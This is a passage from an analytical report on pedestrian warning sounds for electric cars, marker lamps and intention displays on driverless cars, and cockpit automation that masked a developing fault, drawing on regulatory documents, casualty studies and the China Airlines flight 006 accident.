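The bands are one-third octaves, narrow slices of the pitch range. Street noise may cover one band and leave another clear, so a sound with energy in several bands is easier to notice. The UN rule requires the pitch to rise by at least 0.8% for each extra kilometre per hour between 5 and 20 km/h, or about 12% (two semitones) over the whole range. This lets a listener hear a car accelerate. NHTSA had proposed a similar pitch requirement but ultimately required the sound to get louder as the car speeds up.

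The owner's manual warned drivers to use the UN's pause switch only when no pedestrians were near and the surroundings obviously needed no alert. This relied on drivers to notice everyone nearby, but the sound is most useful when a driver hasn't noticed someone. UNECE amended the clause in 2017.

### What the US regulator expected to gain

NHTSA estimated that, without a warning sound, hybrids and electric vehicles of the 2020 model year would injure 2,464 pedestrians and cyclists over the vehicles' lifetimes because people didn't hear them. It expected the sound to prevent 2,390 of those injuries, or 97%, plus 11 involving small low-speed vehicles. The equipment and the fuel needed to carry its weight would cost about $42 million, or $79 per car, which is roughly $17,500 for each injury avoided. NHTSA valued the benefits at $320 million, using a 3% discount rate.

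The estimate assumes that hybrids and conventional cars have different crash rates because they sound different, and that adding a sound that meets the rule removes nearly all of the difference. NHTSA could not check this by comparing hybrids with and without an added sound, because too few had one. But the rule's benefits would still equal its costs if it prevented only about 315 injuries, or about 13% of the number NHTSA expected it to prevent.

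The $42 million in costs doesn't include any cost for the noise itself, which NHTSA considered in a separate environmental assessment. NHTSA says that blind people need to travel independently and without fear, and calls this another dimension of safety. But the $320 million in benefits counts only avoided injuries, so it leaves out blind people who stay at home because the streets have become too hard to navigate.

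### Whether drivers may choose the sound

In 2017, two carmakers' associations asked NHTSA to let drivers choose among several compliant sounds, and later suggested a maximum of five. They argued that no single sound would please every buyer. In 2019, NHTSA proposed allowing any number of sounds, but it later dropped the idea. NHTSA's *Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2022) gives the agency's reasons.

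Organisations of and for blind people disagreed about how much the sounds should vary. The National Federation of the Blind supported a "reasonable number" of sounds, because drivers might then accept them more readily. The American Council of the Blind had once agreed but now wanted a uniform sound that people could recognise quickly. The Seeing Eye wanted all makes of car to sound the same. The Perkins School for the Blind submitted 554 comments from its students, staff and others, and more than half included much the same statement against letting owners choose from a menu of sounds.

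The Federation and the carmakers wrote again in March 2022, pointing out that online guides already showed owners how to disable the sound. They argued that owners would be less likely to do this if they could choose a different sound. NHTSA called this speculative, since the most vocal critics of the rule had asked for silence, not a nicer sound. It concluded that neither side had provided data on safety or on what buyers would accept, and that without it the agency should err on the side of caution.

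The caution is understandable, but the question could have been studied, because the UN rule had allowed drivers a choice since 2016. The owners' guides also show a gap in the US rule. Standard 141 applies to manufacturers, dealers and repair shops, but NHTSA doesn't regulate what owners do to their own cars. An owner who finds the sound irritating can remove it, and the pedestrians who depend on it have no way to know.

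### Pedestrian casualties in Britain

In *Pedestrian safety on the road to net zero*, Edwards, Moore and Higgins compared pedestrian injury rates for electric and hybrid cars and taxis with those for conventional ones in Britain between 2013 and 2017, before the rule took effect. Electric and hybrid vehicles injured 5.16 pedestrians per 100 million miles and conventional vehicles injured 2.40, a ratio of 2.15. In rural areas there was no clear difference (ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.11).

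The urban rates were 12.9 and 4.78 per 100 million miles, a ratio of 2.69. The paper's headline ratio for towns, 2.97, overstates this difference because it is the urban ratio divided by the rural one. It measures how much more the type of car mattered in towns than in the countryside.

Police records didn't show what powered the car in 24% of cases. If all of those cars were conventional, the ratio would fall to 1.63 overall and 2.05 in towns, so the missing records can't explain the whole difference.

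Edwards and colleagues suggest that background noise in towns makes quiet cars harder to hear. That fits the pattern, but so does the use of hybrids as taxis. In 2017, hybrids made up 1.23% of British cars and fully electric cars only 0.12%, so the result is almost entirely about hybrids, and many British hybrids are taxis. Taxis mostly drive on streets full of pedestrians, and would probably hit more of them per mile even with a noisy engine.

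Wadud (2025), in *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles*, separated electric cars from hybrids. From 2019 to 2023, there were 57.8 pedestrian casualties per billion miles for electric cars, 58.9 for conventional cars and 120.1 for hybrids. Electric cars were therefore no more dangerous per mile than conventional ones, and the pedestrians they hit were no more likely to suffer severe injuries. (The two papers estimated mileage differently and arrived at very different rates for conventional cars, so only their ratios are comparable.)

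The hybrid figure may be too high. Wadud assumed that hybrids cover the same distance per year as other cars, but taxis cover three or four times as much as a typical private car. If, for illustration, one hybrid in ten were a taxi driven four times as far as the others, hybrids would have covered 30% more miles than assumed, and their casualty rate would be about 92 instead of 120.

### Whether the sound reduced casualties

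Wadud also compared the five years before the rule with the five years from 2019, when Britain began to require the sound on new models.

| | Casualties per billion miles, 2014–18 | Casualties per billion miles, 2019–23 | Later rate divided by earlier rate | Fall relative to conventional cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric | 137.2 | 57.8 | 0.42 | 47% |
| Hybrid | 201.6 | 120.1 | 0.60 | 26% |
| Conventional | 73.6 | 58.9 | 0.80 | |

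Conventional cars got no warning sound, so their 20% fall is a rough estimate of what would have happened anyway. The last column removes that trend. For electric cars, 0.42 divided by 0.80 is about 0.53, a relative fall of 47%. The hybrid figure depends on the statistical model, and is about 19% instead of 26% with the model Wadud prefers.

Wadud concludes that the rule likely contributed to these declines but warns against firm conclusions. The yearly figures give more reason for doubt. The electric rate dropped from 329 in 2014 to 143 in 2015, long before the rule, and then stayed between 121 and 143 until 2018. It fell to 84 in 2019 and 57 in 2020. But the rule covered only new models, starting in July 2019, so few of the electric cars on the road that year can have had sounds because of it. Some manufacturers may have added them earlier by choice.

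Random variation is far too small to account for the fall. About 154 of the casualties in 2014–18 involved electric cars, so the rate for those years has a margin of error of roughly 16% either way. The extreme figure for 2014 hardly affects the result, because electric cars covered very few miles that year.

A change in where people drove is harder to rule out. Early electric cars had a short range and probably spent much of their time in towns. As batteries improved, owners could take them on motorways, where there are almost no pedestrians. The casualty rate per mile would have fallen even if the cars had remained silent.

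If the sound were responsible, electric cars should also have become safer relative to conventional ones as more of them had it. Britain had 292,000 electric cars at the end of 2021 and 806,000 two years later, and most of the additional cars must have had the sound. Yet the electric rate rose from 0.91 times the conventional rate in 2021 to 1.02 times in 2023. Electric cars were already as safe as conventional ones in 2020, when the rule was new, which counts against the objection that they stopped improving because a sound can only make a quiet car as safe as a noisy one.

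The 47% fall is also too large to be caused by warning sounds alone, even allowing for differences between the two countries. If quiet cars hit 18% more pedestrians than conventional cars, as NHTSA estimated for hybrids, making them audible would prevent at most 15% of their collisions with pedestrians. Automatic braking is another plausible cause, because electric cars are newer on average and more likely to have it.

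Hybrids fit the theory better. Their casualty rate fell from 2.9 times the conventional rate in 2019 to 2.2 times in 2020 and 1.7 times in 2023, a gradual decline that would be expected as cars with a sound replaced silent ones. But the largest drop came in the first year of the pandemic, when people probably took fewer taxis. If private buyers made up a growing share of hybrid owners after that, the rate would have kept falling even without the sounds.

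Wadud suggests comparing collisions at different speeds. The sound plays only at low speed, so if it works, low-speed casualties should have fallen more for electric cars than for conventional ones. Until someone does that analysis, the British figures don't establish whether the sound makes much difference.

### Whether people hear the sound

Experiments can separate the effect of the sound from the effects of brakes, taxi use and batteries. In NHTSA's tests, people heard artificial engine noises from about as far away as real engines, and they noticed some sounds designed around human hearing from twice that distance. Blindfolded sighted people did as well as blind people.

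In a later test, people listened through headphones for sounds set at the lowest level that NHTSA's model predicted they could hear. They noticed a sound with eight frequency bands 4.3 seconds before a car travelling at 10 km/h would have reached them, when it was 12 metres away. With a single band, they had 2.0 to 2.9 seconds, and NHTSA was aiming for at least 2. The final rule requires two or four bands, so the warning time it provides is probably between these results.

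*Effect of Environmental Noise, Distance and Warning Sound on Pedestrians' Auditory Detectability* reports much worse results from Shanghai. Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2021) sat 30 students with their backs to a loudspeaker, played recorded traffic noise and asked whether they could also hear a warning sound. The students heard it less than 20% of the time in every condition. Averaged over all conditions, they detected 11% of the warning sounds played at 51 decibels and 7% of those played at 46.

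Those percentages may be misleading for several reasons. Hsieh and colleagues used minimum levels from a Chinese standard, which are 4 to 5 decibels below the UN's overall minimums. They also left out tyre noise, which would help people notice a real car. Strangely, the students did no better at 2 metres from the loudspeaker than at 10. Every trial included a warning sound, so the experiment can't show how many positive answers were guesses.

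Still, a legal minimum volume cannot guarantee that people will hear a car on a loud street. Hsieh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which even a conventional car was not always audible against background noise of 67 decibels. A warning sound quiet enough for a residential road at night may therefore be inaudible beside a main road at rush hour.

### Telling where several cars are

Most of this research tested one car at a time, but a person crossing a car park may have several around them. *Auditory localization of multiple stationary electric vehicles* (Müller, Forssén and Kropp, 2025) tested how well people can locate several cars by ear. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, 52 people with normal hearing stood inside a ring of 24 loudspeakers hidden behind a curtain. They had ten seconds to point a modified water gun at every car they heard.

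The researchers compared a petrol engine with three warning sounds modelled on real electric cars. One had two pure tones, another had 25 tones, and the third had two narrow bands of noise. All met the US and UN minimums in at least two frequency bands, and the researchers adjusted them to sound equally loud.

People located a single car well with every sound. Their average error was below 6 degrees, and the sound they located most slowly took them only 0.66 seconds longer than the engine. They did much worse when two or three cars made the same type of sound.

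| Cars playing the two-tone sound | Average error in direction | Average time to locate each car |
|---|---|---|
| One | Below 6° | Not much longer than for an engine |
| Two | 21° | 3.9 seconds |
| Three | 27° | 4.1 seconds |

Nobody located every car in the trials where all three made the two-tone sound, and 20 of the 52 people missed more than half of the cars. When all three cars had petrol engines, 45 people located every one. Results for the other two warning sounds fell in between. Locating cars might be easier in a real car park, because they would be moving, unlike those in the experiment, and most people could see them. But a blind person would have to rely on the sounds, and some cars might be hidden behind others, which none were in the experiment.

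For all four sounds, people made the largest errors when the second car made the same type of sound as the first. The uniform sound that organisations asked for would make it easier to recognise an electric car, but could make it harder to tell where each one is. People could recognise the petrol engines as cars and still tell them apart, which suggests that a regulator could require a shared character, with energy spread across many frequencies, without requiring every car to play the same notes.

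Neither the US nor the UN rule tests whether people can locate a car by its warning sound. Earlier research for NHTSA found that people notice pure tones sooner than bands of noise, so a manufacturer that designs for early detection could choose a sound that is hard to locate. The US Act calls for a sound that conveys direction and location as well as presence, but a two-tone sound can meet the standard and still convey little about location when several cars are playing it.

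### The people who have to listen

Several cars together may also be more annoying than one. In *Perceived Annoyance in Multi-source Electric Vehicle AVAS Environments*, Kullukcu, Krautwurm and colleagues (2026) had ten people listen through headphones to simulated cars passing at 20 km/h. On an annoyance scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 46.4 for single cars and 52.9 for two cars passing at the same moment. When the second car followed one or two seconds later, the average was almost as high, but ratings varied so much between listeners that the increase over a single car was not statistically significant.

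Differences in sound level didn't explain the ratings, which suggests that a decibel limit, such as the UN's, gives only partial protection. But ten people's ratings of short recordings can't show what it is like to live beside a junction. The Chalmers researchers have begun a follow-up study of how the sounds affect people who are not using the road, according to the university's *Electric cars and their warning signals difficult to locate at low speed*.

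A warning sound that made electric cars as loud as conventional ones would leave a street no noisier than before, but residents would lose some of the quiet that electric cars could have brought. Without the sound, electric cars are almost 8 decibels quieter than conventional ones at 10 km/h but only 2 decibels quieter at 30 km/h, so residents would lose little on faster roads.

The noise mostly affects people who live near car parks, junctions and slow streets, where cars spend the most time at the speeds the rules cover. These residents are better off than the neighbours of Waymo's charging lots, because many of them also walk along those streets and benefit from the sound. But they also hear it at three in the morning, when there may be nobody on the street to warn.

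Alternatively, a car could detect pedestrians and brake, or make a noise only when somebody is near. When UNECE adopted its regulation, it said it intended to develop measures that don't rely on sound, taking pedestrian detection into account. *New Risk Situations Related to Low Noise from Electric Vehicles* notes that such measures could reduce risk while keeping cities quiet, but that researchers have paid them little attention. These measures would suit sighted pedestrians better than blind ones, because automatic braking may prevent a collision but doesn't help a blind person decide when to cross or keep a straight line while crossing.

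The UN rules have moved towards allowing more sound. Negotiators working on the amendments that took effect in January 2025 discussed optional sounds for stationary cars and for cars travelling above 20 km/h, when the law doesn't require any. The European Commission's expert objected that the new text went further towards "disconnecting AVAS from safety issues", according to meeting records published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. If a manufacturer adds sound only to give its cars a distinctive character, residents hear more noise and pedestrians are no safer.

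### A car's presence and its driver

Almost all the cars in the British figures had human drivers, and the danger came from a quiet motor. Pedestrians can tell from the warning sound only that a car is there and roughly how it is moving, not whether the driver has seen them or whether the car will stop.

The same sound would work equally well on a driverless car. In February 2025, a UN working group considered a proposal to apply Regulation 138 to automated vehicles, but postponed it until other groups had settled the definitions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R138*. A pedestrian who hears such a car coming can step back in time, but needs another signal, such as an exterior marker lamp, to know whether a human is driving.

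## Lights and displays on driverless cars

A pedestrian can look for a nod or a wave from a driver before stepping off the kerb, and a police officer can question the driver. Neither is possible when the driver's seat is empty. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and stopped it, but there was no driver to fine.

Engineers have proposed two kinds of light for driverless cars. A marker lamp on the outside of the car shows that an automated system is driving. An intention display, such as a lit word or a moving strip of light on the front of the car, shows what the car will do next, for example that it is stopping to let someone cross. Regulators are working on marker lamps, but most experiments with pedestrians have tested intention displays, so much of the research is only indirectly relevant to the rules.

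### How much pedestrians rely on drivers

Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021) observed 701 encounters between pedestrians and drivers at six places in three European countries for *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*. Drivers seldom sounded the horn or flashed their headlights, and both drivers and pedestrians rarely used hand gestures. Pedestrians relied mostly on how the car was moving.

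In *Ghost Driver* (2016), a field experiment at Stanford University, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a human driver inside a costume shaped like a car seat and drove the car past 67 people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. People reported seeing no driver but dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. That movement unsettled them, and a lamp showing that a machine was driving would not have explained it.

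The driver's face may still be useful despite these results. A nod may matter most in the few encounters where the car's movement is ambiguous, such as when it has stopped and the pedestrian can't tell why.

### The American proposal

On 23 October 2026, NHTSA proposed adding marker lamps to Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 108, which covers lighting. The lamps would be cyan, a blue-green that other road users would not confuse with red brake lights, amber indicators or white headlamps.

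A vehicle could have four to eight cyan lamps, with one or two at each end and on each side, all at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground. Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, adds that a single front or rear lamp would have to be on the vehicle's centreline, and that carmakers couldn't add extra cyan lights along the body. All the lamps would shine steadily and switch on and off together. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*, notes that the proposal would also cover driverless trucks.

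The cyan lamps would be lit only while the automated system is driving and no occupant is expected to watch the road. They would stay off in a car that steers itself but needs its driver to supervise. A police officer who sees somebody in the driver's seat looking at a phone could tell from the lamps whether that person is responsible for watching the road.

NHTSA expects the lamps to help police and other road users distinguish driverless cars from human-driven ones. It also wants to prevent inconsistent designs that could confuse or distract people, according to Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026). The proposal is part of a wider effort to remove requirements that assume a human driver. NHTSA has said that once it finishes updating its standards, makers of driverless cars may no longer need individual exemptions.

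NHTSA has not quantified any safety benefit from the lamps and considers the available information insufficient to require them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren't Expected to Monitor* (2026). It expects no regulatory costs, because manufacturers that find the lamps too expensive or too risky can leave them off. O'Neill (2026), in *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars*, describes the aim as streamlining more than compulsion. Public comments were due by 25 November.

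### Mercedes and China

Mercedes-Benz had already tried turquoise lights on American roads. In December 2023, California allowed it to use them on test cars, and Nevada allowed it to use them on production cars. It put the lights in the headlamps, rear lamps and door mirrors of cars with Drive Pilot, a system that lets the driver stop watching the road in some motorway traffic. Potter traces the American proposal to these trials, which ran until 2025, but the technical specifications come from J3134, a voluntary standard that the engineering association SAE first published in 2019.

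A marker lamp is useful on a car using Drive Pilot because the car looks ordinary and has a person in the driver's seat. A Waymo taxi has less need for a lamp because its bulky sensors and empty driver's seat already show that it is driving itself, at least by day and at close range.

China is studying similar lamps for higher levels of automation, according to Potter. Some Chinese carmakers have also fitted turquoise lights that come on during driver assistance, when the driver still has to watch the road. If both uses spread, a turquoise light could mean either that nobody needs to watch the road or that the driver must.

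### The United Nations drafts

The UN's lighting group has been working towards its own regulation. In April 2025, its chair encouraged a task force to draft one after Japan presented a survey of drivers' opinions, according to the meeting record attached to a briefing by SAE (2025). That October, the chair, France, Japan and the European parts makers' association supported making the lamps visible from every direction so that pedestrians as well as police could see them, according to the record of a later SAE briefing.

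The drafts have changed since. The version of June 2026, GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), came from an international group of vehicle lighting experts. ("ADS" stands for automated driving system.)

| | US proposal, October 2026 | GTB draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Front and rear lamps | Optional | Required |
| Side lamps | Optional, but part of the set | Required or optional, depending on vehicle length |
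| Colour | Cyan | Blue-green turquoise |
| Minimum height | 381 mm | 250 mm |
| When lit | No occupant is expected to watch the road | Fully automated mode only, with no manual switch |

The June draft sets the brightness of the front lamps at 50 to 300 candela by day and 10 to 125 candela at night. A candle gives about one candela. The ranges differ because a lamp bright enough to see in sunlight could dazzle people after dark. The task force was still debating where to set the boundary between day and night.

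By September, GTB was working on a draft that applied to lamps "if fitted" and tentatively stated that countries may prohibit them. In another version, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the lamps turn on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that ban them. Under that version, a car's lamps could turn off when it crossed a border, even though the same software was still driving.

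UNECE's *Autonomous Vehicle Signalling Requirements* (2026) lists other open questions, including whether the lamps comply with the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic, and whether they could go on the roof. In April 2026, the lighting group decided to continue its technical discussions and scheduled its next session for 20 to 23 October (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### Displays that show what the car will do

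In simulations, pedestrians act on the information that intention displays give them. De Clercq, Dietrich and colleagues (2019), in *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles*, put 28 people in virtual-reality headsets beside a simulated street and had them hold down a button while they felt safe to cross. When a car was yielding, participants felt safe for more of its approach if it had a display. The researchers tested front brake lights, a sweeping light, a smiley and the word "WALK", and participants found the word the least ambiguous.

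Text also performed best for the four-legged robot in the earlier experiments on body language. But a word on a car can safely address only one person. If two people are waiting at different points along the kerb, both may think "WALK" is meant for them, and the car may have seen only one of them. A display that describes the car's action, such as "STOPPING", avoids giving an instruction, though people still have to work out where the car will stop.

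On a real road, displays appear to matter less. Clamann, Aubert and Cummings (2017), in *Evaluation of Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication Displays for Autonomous Vehicles*, disguised a van as a driverless vehicle and fitted a display to its front. Fifty people decided when to cross as it approached. The displays did not clearly improve their decisions, and the researchers concluded that pedestrians would probably keep to old habits, such as judging the gap to an approaching vehicle. This result fits the European observations of ordinary traffic and suggests that headset studies exaggerate the benefit of displays, perhaps because people pay unusual attention to a simulated car's lights when it is the only car to look at.

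A car can make its movement clearer without any display by braking early and firmly, much as a robot can move to one side of a corridor to show where it will pass. Driverless cars have not always moved this clearly. In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen studied publicly uploaded videos of Waymo and Tesla cars. Some cars failed to yield, and others stayed put after another road user had yielded to them. People may misread a car that hesitates like this, whatever its lamps show, and a better driving program would help more than a brighter display.

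### When people trust the light too much

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested what happens when a display is wrong. Sixty people each made 50 crossings on foot in a room-sized simulator. The display normally lit up only when the car was going to yield. In two of the trials it lit up and the car kept going. The first time this happened, 35% of the participants walked onto the road.

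Half of the participants had learned to expect the light one second before the car began to slow, and the other half one second after. Those who got the early light crossed sooner in normal trials, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people the false signal misled. So delaying the light until the brakes are on loses some of its benefit without clearly protecting people from a false signal.

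A light that only marks a car as automated can also make people overconfident. Faas, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Pedestrians' Trust in Automated Vehicles*, showed 67 people videos of automated cars and measured when they would cross. One group saw only the marker light, while the other also saw a signal when the car was going to yield. After a few encounters, people in both groups trusted the cars more and crossed earlier. When a car then failed to yield, the odds of a collision were 7.3 times higher in the group with only the marker light.

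A plausible reason is that people had learned to expect cars with the marker light to stop, so the light didn't help them when one failed to. People in the other group could notice that the yielding signal was missing. Participants were watching videos and were in no danger, so the figure shouldn't be read as a forecast of injuries. It is still a reason for concern about the American proposal, which covers the type of light that did worse in the comparison and includes no signal for yielding.

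### A game of chicken at the crossing

Pedestrians may also exploit cars that they correctly trust. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats an encounter at a crossing as a game of chicken. Each side wants the other to give way, but both do badly if neither does. The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each cell is the pedestrian's payoff, and the second is the payoff for the people in the car.

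| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks | 1, 0 | −100, −20 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

A pedestrian is better off walking if they expect the car to yield and waiting if they expect it to keep going. When the car keeps going with probability q, walking is worth (1 − q) × 1 − q × 100 on average, and waiting is worth 0. Walking is better only if q is below 1/101, or about 1%, so a small chance that a human driver is distracted or aggressive is enough to keep people on the kerb.

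A driverless car that always brakes for people has a q of zero. Once pedestrians know this, they can walk out whenever they like, and the car's best response is to stop every time. Millard-Ball expects this to make driverless cars slow in busy city streets and so less attractive to buy or ride in. He also sees a possible benefit, since it might make neighbourhoods better for walking. Other outcomes he considers include stricter rules for pedestrians and people choosing to keep driving themselves.

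The marker lamp matters because pedestrians can use it to identify the cars they can safely step in front of. Suppose half of the cars on a street are driverless and never hit anyone, while human drivers fail to stop 3% of the time. If pedestrians can't tell the cars apart, they face an average risk of 1.5% and wait for every car. With lamps, they walk in front of the marked cars and wait for the rest. Pedestrians gain 1 at every marked car and its passengers lose 1, while nothing changes for human drivers.

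If human drivers are safer and fail to stop only 1.5% of the time, the average risk is 0.75% and pedestrians walk in front of every car, including human-driven ones. With lamps, they would walk only in front of lit cars, because the risk from an unlit car is above the 1% threshold. Their average payoff per car would rise from 0.24 to 0.5. The lamp can therefore encourage pedestrians to exploit driverless cars and also protect them from human drivers. Which effect is larger depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

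### Whether people do exploit the cars

Some direct evidence comes from *Behavioral adaptations of conventional drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022), a field test in the Netherlands in which 18 people drove near a car that looked automated but had a human driver. After receiving favourable information about automated cars, participants pulled out into smaller gaps in front of it. The car's recognisable appearance and reputation for caution together affected how people drove, as the game predicts, though this was a test drive with only 18 volunteers.

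Pedestrians in *Ghost Driver* showed no such pattern, but most of them met the car only once and had no time to learn how readily it would yield. People in San Francisco have had more time. In autumn 2024, a Waymo passenger filmed two men standing in front of her taxi and asking for her phone number. The car would not drive at them, so she had to wait. The incident shows that exploiting the car's caution can harm the passenger more seriously than a delay would, though a single case can't show how common such exploitation is.

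Companies can also change how their cars drive. In late 2025, a Waymo manager told *The Wall Street Journal* that its cars needed to become "confidently assertive". A car that edges forward while keeping the ability to stop could look as if it might not yield, which is enough to give pedestrians a reason to wait. But the car would still stop for a pedestrian who stepped out anyway, and a pedestrian who believed it might not stop could be frightened out of crossing where they had priority.

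### Attacks, impostors and stigma

In April 2026, the international carmakers' association, OICA, told the UN group that it opposed making the lamps compulsory. It argued that nobody had demonstrated a net safety benefit in real traffic, and cited concerns including violence against marked vehicles, robbery of cargo, dangers to children, hacking and spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

The worry about violence has some basis. A crowd in San Francisco burned an empty Waymo in February 2024, and protesters in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025. Those cars were recognisable without a lamp, so a lamp would mainly increase the danger to vehicles that otherwise look ordinary, such as a private car carrying a child alone or an unattended truck that a thief could stop by standing in front of it.

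A human driver could cheaply imitate a driverless car by buying cyan lights, then use a phone at the wheel and hope that police would assume the car was driving itself. Pedestrians who had learned to walk in front of marked cars would then rely on a human who wasn't looking. A rule against misuse would deter some people, but police would need a way to check whether a marked car was driving itself.

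A special light may also stigmatise the technology by suggesting that these cars are dangerous. Supporters expect the opposite, and UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a proposal to the task force that September, lists better social acceptance among the benefits. Neither side has much evidence, and the effect could easily change as people gain experience with the cars, because the lamp would promote the technology when the cars drive well but remind people of a crash after a well-publicised one.

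### Police, fire engines and ambulances

Emergency workers have the clearest need to recognise driverless cars, because they have to deal with whatever vehicle is in the way. The US Department of Transportation has told developers to stop their cars from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the department as saying that a driverless car that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public". According to the UN proposal, marker lamps are expected to help emergency vehicles get through.

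A firefighter who sees a cyan lamp can call the operating company instead of wasting time shouting at the driver. But the lamp doesn't make the car recognize a hand signal or move off a hose. The car still needs to respond correctly, or the company needs to answer the phone. California requires companies to keep a dedicated line for emergency services, and since July 2026 has let police send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

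Someone about to walk in front of a stopped driverless car, or reach into one after a crash, needs to know whether it might drive away. If the lamp goes out whenever the car is parked, people can't tell from a dark lamp whether the system is off or waiting. In July 2026, the UN task force asked governments whether the lamps should work in parking conditions, according to UNECE's *AV signalling* (2026).

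### What an unlit car reveals

Driverless cars without lamps would remain legal under the American proposal, so an unlit car could have a human driver, a human supervising software, or nobody.

When lamps are optional, the lack of one becomes a less reliable sign of a human driver as driverless cars become more common. If driverless cars make up 10% of traffic and half of them have lamps, 95 of every 100 cars have no lamp and 5 of those are driverless, so a car without a lamp has about a 5% chance of being driverless. If driverless cars make up 60% of traffic and half still have lamps, 70 cars have no lamp and 30 of those are driverless, which raises the chance to 43%. Fitting lamps to 90% of the driverless cars would reduce this to 13%.

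If lamps identifying driverless cars were optional, the cars whose passengers lose most from being recognised would be the least likely to have them lit. A taxi company might want its cars recognised, but a haulier worried about robbery, or a carmaker whose customers are tired of pedestrians stepping out in front of them, would leave the lamps off. Websites that refuse service to identified software agents create the same incentive to leave agents unmarked.

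If the lamp is optional, an unlit car may still be driverless. Pedestrians can deal with this by assuming that any unlit car might not stop, which is sensible anyway. But an officer directing traffic around a crash needs to know whether a car has a driver to signal to or whether to call the company that runs it. A compulsory lamp would be considerably more useful to that officer than an optional one, even if it didn't help pedestrians.

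## Cockpit automation that acted without telling the pilots

A marker lamp would show people outside a car that a machine is driving it. Airline pilots already know when the autopilot is on, because they switch it on themselves, but they often can't tell how hard it is working or why. Silent automation acts, or compensates for a fault, without alerting the person supervising it. It is especially dangerous when it compensates well, because the aircraft seems steady until the automation can no longer correct the problem.

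### China Airlines flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, almost ten hours into a flight from Taipei to Los Angeles, when its outer right engine lost power. *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses flight recorder data to reconstruct what happened next almost second by second.

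With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder, so it turned the control wheel to the left to keep the wings level. It could turn the wheel at most 22.9 degrees. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot had to turn the wheel further.

| Seconds after the engine stopped | Position of the control wheel | Angle of the wings |
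|---|---|---|
| −12 (engine already failing) | 7° left | 2° left |
| 28 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 61 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 76 | At or near the limit | Level |
| 111 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 128 (captain disconnects the autopilot) | 20° left | 64° right |

The crew knew that the engine had failed, and the flight engineer was trying to restart it. The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed and had missed the autopilot's correction, which increased drag and slowed the aircraft further. For more than a minute after the engine stopped, the wings stayed nearly level and the heading barely changed. Apart from the airspeed, only the control wheel showed that the situation was getting worse, and the captain didn't normally check it when scanning his instruments.

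He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose more quickly. The aircraft rolled over and fell about 31,000 feet in less than two and a half minutes. The pilots thought the instruments showing their angle to the horizon had failed, and they regained control only after coming out of the clouds at about 11,000 feet. The outer parts of the horizontal tail had broken off, but the crew landed safely in San Francisco. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

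The NTSB blamed the captain for failing to monitor his instruments and relying too much on the autopilot. The procedure in his training manual was to trim the rudder after an engine failure and then disconnect the autopilot, and he had more than three minutes to do so. But the NTSB also concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights without an accident, so the autopilot's lack of warning made this accident more likely but not inevitable.

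### Norman's case for better feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman used flight 006 to argue that engineers were drawing the wrong lesson from such accidents. Many people blamed "overautomation", meaning that machines had taken over too much of the work. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, a paper that the Royal Society published the following year, blamed poor feedback. The argument has five steps:

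1. People need feedback to control anything. A pilot flying by hand feels every correction, and so notices when the corrections grow.
2. An autopilot makes the corrections instead, and usually makes them well, but the pilot no longer feels them.
3. No autopilot can handle every fault. If one could, there would be no need for a pilot.
4. If the autopilot hides a growing fault, the pilot has to take over when the fault is at its worst, without knowing what it is.
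5. Handing over control doesn't have to cause this. A captain who lets the first officer fly also stops feeling the corrections, but a good first officer would say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more".

Norman concludes that designers should improve the feedback, and need not remove the automation. Designers tend to leave feedback out because the equipment works without it. An autopilot that keeps the wings level meets its specification even if the pilots don't know how it does so.

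A less serious incident from 1987 supports the argument. A flight engineer noticed that the fuel in one tank was falling, although all three engines were supposed to be drawing from another. He didn't know why, but he mentioned it to the captain, which led the crew to discover a fuel leak. The captain then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. The autopilot had been compensating for a wing that was losing fuel. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll.

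The fifth step is the weakest, because human colleagues can be silent too. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod while its captain was incapacitated, possibly dead from a heart attack. The first officer had noticed that the captain wasn't answering, but the captain hardly ever answered. Norman also describes a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be incapacitated during an approach to landing, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

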